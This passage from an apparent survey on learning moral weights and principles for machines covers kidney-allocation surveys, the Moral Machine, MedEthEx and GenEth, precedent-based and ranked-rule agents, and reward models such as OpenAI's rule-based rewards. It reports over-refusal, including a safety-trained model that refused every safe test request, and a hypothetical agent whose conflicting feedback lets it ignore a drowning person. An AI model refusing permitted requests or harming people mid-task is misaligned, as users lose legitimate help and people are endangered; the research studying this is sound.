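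- Patient A would gain 10 years and has two children.
- Patient B would gain 12 years and has one child.
- Patient C would gain 14 years and has no children.

A beats B and B beats C, because in each pair the years are close and the winner has more children. But C beats A, because their four-year difference is too large to ignore. No fixed totals can produce this circle, so a designer who wants fixed weights has to treat one of the three verdicts as a mistake, even though the interviewee applied the rule correctly each time.

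*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds thresholds, diminishing returns and similar rules into the fitted model, and reports high accuracy on the kidney data. Two papers from 2026 continue the work on transplants. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* extends the approach to hearts, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* examines whether language models show the same disagreement and indecision as people.

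### Averaging people who disagree

Even perfectly consistent people disagree. The largest collection of such disagreements comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to fit 23 weights for each visitor, then averaged each weight across visitors. The averaged model gave the same result as a vote among the individual models in 98 per cent of cases with two options and 95 per cent of cases with ten.

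This shows that averaging the models loses little compared with letting them vote. It doesn't show that the models describe the visitors well. Each visitor had answered only about 14 questions on average, whereas in a test on simulated voters with ten weights each, Noothigattu and colleagues' method needed 100 answers per voter to reach 92 per cent accuracy.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, learn more from the same sparse answers by using a hierarchical model. In this model each person's weights vary around a group norm, and the norm and the individual weights are estimated together. The model also estimates how the weights correlate, so if people who care about infants tend to care about pregnant women, an answer about one is evidence about the other. Kim and colleagues fitted the model to eight of each person's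 answers and predicted the next five. Its accuracy improved as they added more people, whereas a model that fitted each person separately gained nothing from the others' answers. However, the hierarchical model treats someone with unusual views as fairly typical until that person has answered enough questions to show otherwise.

Neither approach solves the problem with using one set of weights for everybody. Suppose Ann and Ben are deciding whether a kidney should go to a patient with young children or a patient who would live longer. Both give the longer life a weight of 10. Ann gives the children a weight of 8, whatever their age. Ben gives children a weight of 1 but treats their youth as an amplifier of weight 7, so under the multiplicative formula their weight is 1 × (1 + 7) = 8. Both conclude that the patient who would live longer must get the kidney.

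| | Default weight of children | Amplifier for youth | Final weight | Longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Ben | 1 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Average of the two | 4.5 | 3.5 | 20.25 | 10 |

The averaged weights give the kidney to the parent, a verdict both of them reject. This can't happen in a graph that contains only reasons, because if two sets of weights fit a verdict, their average fits it too. Even there, the average may be a view that nobody holds. If half of a hospital's staff think a criminal record is irrelevant and the other half give it a weight of 10, the average weight is 5.

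Averaging can also give a minority less influence than its size warrants. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) treats each group's weights as an arrow and measures disagreement by the angle between the arrows. Two groups agree about everything at 0 degrees and about nothing at 180. In this model, a minority loses influence as its views move further from the majority's. A minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of disputed cases when the angle is 90 degrees, but only about one in eight when it is 150. If groups can misreport their weights to get their way, either the reports never stabilise or the majority wins every dispute. These results assume that everyone within a group agrees and that disputes of every kind are equally common, but Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem would remain if views varied within each group.

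An alternative is to look for several kinds of judge. Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus do this with a latent class model, which uses people's choices to sort them into a small number of classes and estimate each class's weights and share of the population. They compared an imaginary policymaking machine that used one set of weights with another that kept the classes separate, and found cases in which the two would choose different policies. If the classes disagree, a machine can report the disagreement instead of averaging over it. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) also models differences between people, with a method that economists developed to study the market for cars. But a class's share of the population only measures how popular its view is, and someone still has to decide how much popularity should count.

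### Asking about facts and asking about rules

The wording of a question can change the labels that weights are fitted to. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people label the same thing differently depending on whether they are asked a factual question (whether a feature is present) or a normative one (whether a rule about that feature has been broken). Researchers often assume the answers are interchangeable and use factual labels to train models that judge rule-breaking. Balagopalan and colleagues show that this introduces a notable measurement error.

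Maria's case suggests that a person can break a promise without violating the rule that people should keep their promises. She plainly broke her promise to come to dinner, but many people will say she did not violate the rule, because they take it to allow for a drowning child. A designer who recorded every broken promise as a forbidden act would teach the computer that keeping a promise always outweighs other moral reasons.

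In a normative graph, only answers to the normative question can serve as verdicts, while answers to the factual question belong in the description of the case. The kidney surveys asked who *should* receive the kidney. But when Keswani and colleagues asked their interviewees how they had decided, many confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

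In Alcaraz and colleagues' experiments, random errors did little harm because they favoured no particular weights. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly expect much of the noise in the Moral Machine data to cancel out, but a bias that the judges share would remain.

Suppose that heavy drinking should count 1 against a patient, because it makes the new kidney less likely to last, but that every judge adds another 2 out of disapproval. Their verdicts will be the same as if drinking deserved a weight of 3, so the computer will fit a weight of about 3. Recruiting more judges would make that figure more precise without correcting it. Held-out cases would appear to confirm it, because the same judges decided them. If the designer left drinking off the list, some of the bias could end up in the weight of another attribute common among drinkers, where an inspector would find it even harder to notice.

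Freedman and colleagues' participants may have had a bias like this when they ranked heavy drinkers below patients with a past cancer. In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, some people saw drinking as evidence about how well a patient would look after a new kidney, while others wanted to hold patients responsible for their past. It is a moral question whether the second attitude is a prejudice or a legitimate concern for responsibility, and either could produce the same fitted weight.

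Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the product of what someone values and how well that person acts on it. Any behaviour fits many combinations of the two. The judges might value sobriety at 3 and make no mistakes, or value it at 1 and be biased against drinkers. They might even value heavy drinking and always choose the opposite of what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out all the absurd combinations, because some are about as simple as any sensible one. To separate values from errors, a researcher has to assume something about what counts as an error, and observing more behaviour cannot supply that assumption.

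People's opinions about their own judgements are one source of such assumptions. Most of Freedman and colleagues' participants, for example, did not think race was an acceptable basis for choosing between patients. The researchers therefore left it out of the descriptions so that it could not directly affect anyone's choices, though they admit that subtler biases could remain. This method relies more on people's stated principles than on their choices in particular cases. That is reasonable for race, but less obviously so when someone calls an attribute irrelevant and then, after thinking about an actual patient, decides that it matters.

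### From what people judge to what is right

Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson object that fitting weights to people's answers derives an "ought" from an "is". A survey showing that most people would give a kidney to the younger of two patients doesn't establish that the younger patient ought to get it, just as a survey in a bigoted town wouldn't establish that bigotry is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) applies this objection to the Moral Machine website. Designers of a moral machine presumably want it to be moral, but using a model of the website visitors' answers would build those visitors' biases into cars.

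The paper considers treating the fitted weights as measures of utility and saying that the car acts rightly because it maximises utility. This at least supplies an ethical principle, but the weights reflect whom strangers would choose to save, which is at best a rough indication of how much good each choice would do. Noothigattu and colleagues defend their system more modestly. They propose using society's view as an approximation because ethicists don't agree on the correct principles, and only when the law and every technical way of avoiding the accident have failed.

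Another reply is that the verdicts were meant as evidence of what is right, as Ross thought, and not as premises from which to deduce it. Rawls turned this idea into a method called reflective equilibrium. One starts with considered judgements, the ones people make when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain. One then looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, one may revise either, and one continues until the principles and judgements fit together.

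A computer could help with this by finding weights that account for most of the judgements and listing the judgements that don't fit. A person would still have to decide whether to revise the weights or the judgement in each case. On this view, the objection is right about any method that accepts survey answers as final, but it doesn't rule out using them as a starting point.

People's judgements are a better starting point the more considered they are. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, participants took a median of six seconds to answer a repeated comparison and had no stake in the result. Having no stake helps people to be impartial, but six seconds leaves little time to reflect on who should get a kidney. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a more promising case, in which some of them worked with a food charity in Pittsburgh. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees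 compared organisations that could receive donated food, and many of them answered as many as 100 questions. They knew the work and answered thoughtfully, and the fitted models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. But they had interests of their own, so a designer who wants Rawls's kind of evidence may have to consult both people who know the area well and people who have nothing to gain from it.

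## Learning principles or priorities instead of numbers

The people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney patients could say that one feature mattered more than another, but not by how much. Some systems don't need that precision, because they learn a general principle or a ranking of reasons from cases rather than exact weights. In some of these systems, whoever judges a case also names the reason for the verdict, which would be useful information for systems that learn numerical weights too.

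### A principle from four medical cases

Ross left the comparison of duties to judgement. Anderson, Anderson and Armen built MedEthEx, a program that learns a procedure for making this comparison in one kind of dilemma (*An Approach to Computing Ethics*, 2006). The patient, a competent adult, has refused a treatment that a healthcare worker recommended, and the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties are relevant: avoiding harm to the patient, benefiting the patient and respecting the patient's autonomy.

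An ethicist scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for the greatest satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting scores 2 if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous, which means that the patient understands the situation and is not acting under pressure, in pain or from irrational fear. Otherwise it scores 1. MedEthEx then subtracts the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one. It learned from four cases:

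| Refusal | Right action | Avoiding harm | Benefiting | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Medicine for the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, by a patient convinced the cancer has gone | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a large facial growth, by a patient whom the growth has made depressed | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

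The learning method is inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. MedEthEx also stores each case in reverse, with the signs swapped, as a comparison that the rules must reject. Each rule, or clause, sets minimum values for the differences, and one action is preferable to the other if the differences meet every minimum in at least one clause. MedEthEx found four clauses:

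- autonomy at least 3
- avoiding harm at least −1, benefiting at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
- avoiding harm at least 1 and autonomy at least −2
- benefiting at least 3 and autonomy at least −2

In words, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some avoidable harm or forgo a large benefit. Suppose a patient refuses the life-saving antibiotic because of a false rumour. The differences in favour of trying again are 4, 4 and −2, which satisfy the clause about avoiding harm. The differences in favour of accepting are −4, −4 and 2, which satisfy none of the clauses, so the worker should try again.

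Avoiding harm and benefiting can each differ by 0, 2 or 4, and a refusal is either fully autonomous or not. This gives 18 possible cases. The principle gives the right verdict in all 14 cases that MedEthEx was not trained on. Anderson and colleagues based the right verdicts on the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on the intuitions of their project's ethicist.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because 12 of the 14 verdicts follow from the training cases if we assume that doing better on a duty never counts against an action. For example, if the worker must accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, the worker must also accept one that will harm the patient less.

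The other two cases needed a guess. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous and would cause harm, but the treatment would not improve the patient's quality of life. The chemotherapy case involved both harm and a lost benefit, so a clause that required both would have fitted the four training verdicts equally well. MedEthEx required only the harm because it favours clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. Anderson and colleagues say the principle supports Ross's view that avoiding harm counts for more than doing good. The four verdicts don't establish this without the guess, although the guess matched the ethicist's judgment.

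### Could weights have done the same?

Anderson and colleagues chose logic partly because they thought simple weights could not express how the duties are related. This is correct for their scores. Let *a* be the weight of autonomy and *c* the combined weight of the other two duties. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4*c*, and the chemotherapy case requires 2*c* > 2*a*. Doubling the second inequality gives 4*c* > 4*a*, so 3*a* would have to be greater than 4*a*. That is possible only if *a* is negative, which would mean that respecting autonomy counts against an action.

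The problem is the scale, which puts a fully autonomous refusal only one point above a doubtful one. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 instead of 2, weights of 1.1 for avoiding harm, 0.6 for benefiting and 1 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 verdicts. In the antibiotic case, autonomy would outweigh the other two by 7 to 6.8. A normative graph could do the same by treating full autonomy as an amplifier of the reason to accept a refusal.

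The two models would still differ if the patient's infection might spread to other people and this added 0.3 to the case for trying again. The weights would then favour trying again, by 7.1 to 7. Under the learned principle, the worker should still accept, because the clause "autonomy at least 3" sets no minimum for anything else. The four verdicts justify neither the narrow margin nor the absolute priority.

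### Verdicts that contradict each other

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any area where ethicists can supply cases. GenEth starts with a principle that approves every comparison and tightens it as cases arrive. One set of cases concerns whether a car should take control from its driver. In the first, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not take over. Leaving the driver in control is better by 2 on autonomy and equal on everything else. GenEth therefore raises the minimum for autonomy from −2 to −1, which is enough to exclude the reverse comparison.

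In the next case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. Taking over gains 2 on staying in lane and loses 2 on autonomy. This doesn't satisfy the existing clause, so GenEth adds another that allows any action with an advantage of at least 1 on staying in lane. It also changes the original clause to require a difference of at least −1 on staying in lane, because that clause would otherwise allow the car to leave the drifting driver alone. After six cases, the principle has five clauses.

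The learned principle must approve every correct comparison and reject every reversed one, so a single bad verdict can make learning impossible. Suppose the ethicist mistakenly tells MedEthEx that the worker should accept the patient's refusal of the antibiotic, which is based on a false rumour. The differences are −4, −4 and 2. Any clause with minimums low enough to approve this will also approve accepting the refusal of chemotherapy, whose differences are −2, −2 and 2. But the ethicist has already said that accepting that refusal is wrong. No set of clauses fits both verdicts, so somebody has to resolve the conflict before the program can learn a principle.

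Removing a case is only one way to resolve a contradiction between cases. Suppose an ethicist describes cases of speeding only by the driver's autonomy and speed. One driver is rushing a passenger to hospital, and the car should not interfere. Another is driving just as fast for no good reason, and the car should take over. The two descriptions are identical, but the verdicts are opposite. Anderson and Anderson argue that if both verdicts are right, the cases must differ in some morally relevant feature, or in its degree, and the description has left that difference out. Here the ethicist can add a duty to prevent imminent harm to people, which only the hospital case involves. If no such difference exists, the ethicist has to give up one of the verdicts.

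This procedure can improve the list of reasons, which the genetic algorithm of Alcaraz and colleagues can't do. But it needs judges who notice their mistakes and can agree on corrections. Anderson and Anderson train GenEth only on cases on which ethicists agree, and hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

To test GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and refusals of treatment. The ethicists agreed with the principles in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. However, 60 per cent of the questions were training cases, and one ethicist worked on the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. They disagreed most about refusals of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was designed for.

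The principles can also guide a machine with more than two options. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that looks after an elderly person and has seven duties. Its possible actions include recharging its battery, reminding the patient to take medicine and notifying an overseer. The robot compares these actions in pairs and ranks them from best to worst. GenEth can trace each clause of a principle to the cases that produced it, so a person who objects to the robot's choice can find out which earlier verdicts led to it.

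### Learning from precedent

Common-law courts build up rules through individual decisions. In *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty propose that machines could acquire moral information in a similar way. Whoever decides a case names the reason for the decision. That reason then takes priority over all the opposing reasons in the case, taken together. Later decisions may favor either side, as long as they don't contradict the priorities already established.

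In the cake example without the theft, the promise and the man's own pleasure favour eating the cake, while his niece's hunger and her pleasure favour giving it to her. If the first judge decides that he must give her the cake because she is hungry, her hunger then has priority over the promise and his pleasure together, and therefore over either alone. If she is hungry in a later case and only the promise favours eating, the judge must again decide in her favour.

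The decision leaves many other cases open. For example, the man's niece might enjoy the cake but not be hungry, or he might have a new reason to eat it himself, such as having eaten nothing all day. In that second case, another judge could let him eat the cake because of his own hunger. That would give his hunger priority over hers without contradicting the first decision. But letting him eat it because of the promise would give the promise priority over her hunger, which the first decision rules out. So whether a verdict is consistent with earlier decisions can depend on the reason the judge gives for it.

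This method lets many people contribute, and none of them has to foresee every circumstance. But a careless decision binds later judges as firmly as a wise one until someone overrules it. When earlier decisions don't settle a case, the first judge to decide it sets the priority for the rest.

Knoks and Slavkovik list this approach, along with those of Alcaraz and colleagues and of Faroldi, as exceptions in a field that has made little use of the philosophy of reasons. Horty also co-leads AXAIS, a project that aims to translate large collections of rules, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain. Its funder, WWTF, says the project's framework should make it possible to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

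### Agents that learn which reason they neglected

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, adapted Canavotto and Horty's idea to reinforcement learning. Their example is an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a simple simulated world. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, and they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, that person falls in too.

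The agent learns from rewards how to deliver packages, but its moral information consists of Horty's default rules. For example, if someone is drowning, the agent should rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it should wait. At each step, the agent works out its obligations from these rules and their ranking, and a filter blocks every move that would violate those obligations. The agent then chooses among the remaining moves.

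Suppose one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the way. The agent has one rule for attempting a rescue and another for waiting, but it hasn't learned how to rank them, so it picks one at random. If it picks waiting, the filter blocks the step towards the drowning person. A "moral judge", which can be a human or a program, then tells the agent that it should have attempted the rescue because someone was drowning. The agent adds a rule linking drowning to rescue if it doesn't already have one, and ranks that rule above every rule it had acted on. Next time, it will attempt the rescue.

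If the judge had said only that the agent should have attempted the rescue, the agent would not know which fact made this an obligation. Suppose someone was drowning, someone was on the bridge and the package was late. Any one of these three facts, or any combination of them, might have been the reason, which makes seven possibilities. If the judge names the drowning as the reason, only one possibility remains, and the agent can apply that reason in situations where the other two facts are absent.

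Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues use the same kind of feedback in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026). Their main example is an imaginary AI therapist that has two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the therapist does nothing. A moral advisor objects that it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The therapist adds a rule to report danger when harm is foreseeable, and ranks it above the privacy rule, which was the only one that had applied in this case.

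The patient's wishes did not come up in that case, so the new rule is not ranked against respecting them. If the patient sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene, the rules permit either reporting the danger or respecting the request. Baum and colleagues' agent would choose at random. In GRACE, the part of the system that pursues the therapist's ordinary goals would choose, and it might estimate how serious the danger is. Either way, the machine acts without anyone having decided which rule takes priority. A designer could instead have it consult a person whenever the ranking doesn't settle what to do.

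Baum and colleagues only proposed their method. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, with a rule-based program as the judge. In these first experiments, the agent learned its reasons from the judge's feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them. Dargasz also compared it with multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent gets separate rewards for doing its job and for behaving morally. She found the results promising but reported limitations in the design and the prototype. Jahn and colleagues mention another proof of concept, using language models, and plan to study how well such systems learn from human overseers.

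Dargasz's judge follows fixed rules and never contradicts itself, so the set-up avoids a problem that human judges would create. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research. If their agent attempts the rescue and a second judge says it should have waited because someone was on the bridge, the update puts each rule above the other. Under Horty's definitions, each rule then defeats the other and neither creates an obligation. The filter would block nothing, so the agent could continue its delivery even if that meant ignoring the drowning person and pushing the person on the bridge into the water.

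### How much one decision teaches

The first judge's decision about the cake shows how these methods differ from fitting weights. Let *h* be the weight of the niece's hunger, *n* of her pleasure, *p* of the promise and *m* of the man's own pleasure. From the verdict alone, a numerical learner can infer only that *h* + *n* > *p* + *m*. If the judge adds that her hunger was reason enough, it can infer that *h* > *p* + *m*. The original weights, 3 for hunger and 2 for each of the others, fit the verdict because giving her the cake wins by 5 to 4, but they don't fit the reason because hunger alone would lose by 3 to 4. Half of the possible ways to divide the total weight among the four considerations fit the verdict, and a quarter fit the reason.

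The next table shows each method's conclusions about some new cases. The ranked rules belong to an agent that ate the cake and was then told that it should have given the cake away because the niece was hungry.

| New case | Weights, from the verdict alone | Weights, with the reason | Precedent | Ranked rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her hunger and pleasure against the promise | Give | Give | Give | Give |
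| Her hunger against the promise and his pleasure | Open | Give | Give | Give |
| Her hunger against two such promises | Open | Open | Open | Give |
| Her pleasure against the promise | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Ranked rules generalize furthest beyond the decision they were learned from. One rule covers every promise, so once it ranks below the rule about hunger, even ten promises can't outweigh hunger. Dargasz considers an agent that has learned to rank rescue above not pushing people into the water, and says the agent arguably reasons soundly if it pushes one person off a bridge to save another. The same ranking would apply if five people were standing on the bridge. Dargasz acknowledges that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities, and suggests using expected outcomes to rank reasons.

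Precedent can represent many small reasons outweighing a large one only if someone decides such a case. If a judge holds that ten promises together outweigh the niece's hunger, the ruling doesn't settle whether nine would. In MedEthEx and GenEth, much of the adding up happens before the program starts to learn, because the ethicist who scores an action takes account of how many people it affects and for how long. Either program can let small advantages on several duties outweigh a large disadvantage on another only if it has a clause that covers that combination.

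Weights need no extra decisions of this kind, but only because using them means assuming that reasons add up. Suppose one judge has held that the niece's hunger outweighs the promise, and another that her pleasure outweighs his. If all four reasons are present, a numerical learner will return the verdict that the man must give her the cake, since *h* > *p* and *n* > *m* together imply *h* + *n* > *p* + *m*. Precedent leaves this case open. Leaving it open is an advantage if reasons can combine as heat and rain do for Horty's runner, but it wastes evidence if they can't. Knoks and Slavkovik favour caution because promises and harms are different kinds of reason, which makes them doubt that a reason is only a number that one can always add to others.

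Fitting weights works much better when some verdicts are mistaken. In Alcaraz and colleagues' experiments, the computer could ignore verdicts that didn't fit, and random errors had little effect. MedEthEx, precedent and the ranked rules don't tolerate errors this way, so they suit a few carefully considered decisions better than thousands of quick survey answers.

A designer who prefers weights can still ask for reasons and add inequalities such as *h* > *p* + *m* to those from the verdicts. But "because she is hungry" is ambiguous. The judge may mean that hunger would have been enough without the niece's pleasure, so that *h* > *p* + *m*, or that the man would not have had to give her the cake if she hadn't been hungry, so that *n* ≤ *p* + *m*. The original weights fit only the second meaning, so a learner that used the first would exclude them.

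People can also be wrong about their reasons. A learner that relied on the kidney interviewee's claim to ignore a patient's ability to work would have drawn the wrong conclusions from their later choices.

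## Language models that identify reasons, and reward models that weigh them

Every method described so far starts from cases in which someone has already marked the relevant facts. In the cake example, a person has to record that the mother released the man from his promise and that the niece regrets the theft. That is manageable for 200 cases, but not when a machine has to handle thousands of situations described in ordinary prose.

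A language model can do the recording. The designer gives it the description and asks one question for each fact in the normative graph, such as whether the man promised to eat the cake, whether his mother has released him, and whether the niece is hungry. The answers determine which parts of the graph apply, and the graph then gives a verdict. One wrong answer can change the verdict. If the niece regrets the theft and the model misses the release, the promise keeps its weight of 2, and the verdict changes from "giving required" to "both permitted".

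These questions assume that the designer already has a list of reasons. Without one, the model has to find the reasons itself and work out which option each favours.

### Finding the reasons in a description

The neural network Delphi produced a judgement directly from a description, so it supplied no reasons for a graph to weigh. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) add that predicting people's verdicts is different from reasoning well. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic problems would reproduce their mistakes.

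Kaleido, a model that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues released in 2023, came closer to what a graph requires. Given a situation, it listed values, rights and duties that might be relevant, and estimated how relevant each was and whether it supported or opposed the action. Later researchers have given such tasks to general-purpose language models, which need only written instructions.

Judging the direction of a reason seems to be the easier part. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs in which one version was better than the other. When asked a plain question, the typical model preferred the better version in 97 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the kind of pair. This doesn't show whether a model would pick out the same consideration in a longer story with distracting details.

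Kilov and colleagues tested that ability in two experiments. In the first, they gave six models 12 moral vignettes from published research and asked for the morally relevant features, a weight for each feature (adding up to 100), the reasons why the features mattered, an overall judgement and any further information needed. Then 590 people compared the models' answers and answers from members of the public in pairs. Four of the six models did better than the public at identifying relevant features, and none did worse. The best, GPT-4o, would win about 58 per cent of comparisons with a human answer.

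Published vignettes, however, make the relevant features easier to find, because they leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" and "save" that signal what is at stake. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new stories that avoided loaded language and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three models now did worse than the public at finding the relevant features, winning between 41 and 47 per cent of comparisons, and the other three did about as well as the public. Two of the models also did worse at weighting the features.

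These gaps are modest and reflect lay raters' preferences. The researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each story, which raised the standard for the models. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, so either the task needs little expertise or the raters couldn't recognise it. The scores are out of date, because all six models date from 2024 and early 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them. A designer should still test a new model on both tidy and untidy descriptions.

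Two benchmarks suggest further tests. *MoReBench* (2025) marks a model's reasoning against criteria written for each case, including whether it identifies the key considerations and the conflicts between them, avoids irrelevant factors and unwarranted assumptions, and mentions important defeaters, such as a release from a promise. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) puts an irrelevant passage or picture before a scenario and asks for a verdict. The same technique would work on the questions for a graph. If a sentence about the weather changes a model's answer about whether the niece is hungry, the designer shouldn't trust the model to record the facts.

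### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Developers already fit weights to features that a language model has scored, but they do it to train other language models. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that scores the preferred answers higher. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is normally a large neural network, so it is hard to tell what it rewards. A weighted sum of named features is easier to inspect. Each feature describes something about an answer, such as whether it is insulting, and acts as a reason for or against giving that answer.

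Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, built such a reward at OpenAI. They wrote simple statements about an answer, for example that it contains a short apology, that it judges the user or that it includes disallowed content. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. If φ₁ to φₙ are the features and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ their weights, the total reward for an answer is

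*R* = *R*ₕ + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … + *w*ₙφₙ

where *R*ₕ is the score from an ordinary neural reward model that the developers had trained only on helpfulness. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues used pairs in which answer *a* should rank above answer *b*. The penalty for each pair is

max(0, 1 + *R*(*b*) − *R*(*a*))

which is zero only if the better answer leads by at least 1. The computer looks for the weights with the lowest average penalty.

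Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers of varying quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by a written policy, so no one judged these pairs individually. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. The fitted weights therefore reflect the policy rather than a sample of people's verdicts.

The weights also depend on the helpfulness score. Suppose that a polite refusal should rank above a judgmental one, and that *R*ₕ is 1 for both. The weight for being judgmental must then be −1 or lower. If *R*ₕ is instead 2 for the judgmental refusal, the weight must be −2 or lower. If *R*ₕ is 3 for the polite refusal and 1 for the judgmental one, a weight of zero is enough. The policy is the same in all three cases, so an inspector can't take the weight as a measure of how much the policy's writers dislike judgmental answers.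 A small weight may mean only that the helpfulness score already favors the polite refusal.

Adding *R*ₕ also gives the weights a unit, which verdicts alone cannot provide. In one test, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, then multiplied them all by ten. A medium-sized model trained with the original weights refused in the ideal style in 2.9 per cent of the cases where it should have refused. The figure was 67.5 per cent with the larger weights and 76.7 per cent with fitted weights.

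The largest grader judged 93.6 per cent of the statements correctly and the smallest 43.8 per cent. Fifteen statements are relevant to a firm refusal, so if the largest grader's errors were independent, it would judge all of them correctly only about 37 per cent of the time. But with that grader, the total reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in only 0.3 per cent of comparisons for requests that called for a firm refusal and 1.5 per cent for requests that the model should answer.

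Mu and colleagues then trained large models with different rewards, and researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training signal | Answers without unsafe content (%) | Safe requests not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based reward | 97.3 | 97.0 |

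The first attempt with human comparisons had gone much worse and produced a model that refused every safe request in the test set. Annotators had included a bad refusal in only a third of the comparisons for safe requests, so the neural reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. The researchers discovered this only after training, but with a weighted sum they could have checked beforehand for a penalty on refusing safe requests.

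### Longer lists of criteria

A year earlier, *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) fitted weights to human comparisons of answers. A language model scored each answer on 13 features, including factuality, readability and level of detail, and logistic regression found the weights that best predicted which answer people preferred.

In 2026, researchers extended the idea to much longer lists. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, had a language model compare good and bad answers and write down criteria that told them apart, which produced a bank of about 1,000 criteria. For a prompt *x*, the lead of one answer over another is

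*F* = α₁(*x*)*w*₁*z*₁ + α₂(*x*)*w*₂*z*₂ + …

Here *z* shows which answer does better on a criterion and by how much, *w* is the criterion's general weight, and α(*x*) is its relevance to the prompt. For example, a criterion about computer code can have zero relevance to a prompt about safety. The model learns the weights and relevance together from about 36,600 human comparisons, using the same loss function as logistic regression.

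On a benchmark of answers that are hard to tell apart, accuracy at picking the better answer was 82.8 per cent with the learned criteria, 83.1 per cent with criteria that people had written for each prompt, and 59.0 per cent with criteria that the judging model wrote for itself. When Sun and colleagues kept the six selected criteria for each prompt but weighted them equally, accuracy fell from 82.8 to 64.3 per cent. This loss of 18.5 points is slightly smaller than the one Alcaraz and colleagues found with equal weights, although here equal weighting also removed the adjustment for relevance.

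The learned and human criteria had nearly equal scores, but they disagreed about which answer was better in 27 per cent of the pairs. When they disagreed, each was right about half the time. A designer who compared only their accuracy would think them almost interchangeable.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. Three smaller open models each scored answers on these criteria, then read the constitution and ranked the same answers. The researchers fitted a set of weights to each model's rankings, using the logistic formula extended from pairs to whole rankings. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) instead replaces the numerical weights of a reward model with written criteria, which a language model applies directly.

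### Would another fit give the same weights?

Anyone interpreting a fitted weight needs to know whether a different sample of comparisons would have produced the same weight. The obvious check is to fit the weights on several different samples and compare them one by one. Mu and colleagues neither publish their fitted weights nor report such a check. Go and colleagues came closer by fitting two models to separate halves of their data, with 10,000 comparisons in each. The two models gave similar scores to the same answers, while the scores from two ordinary neural reward models diverged.

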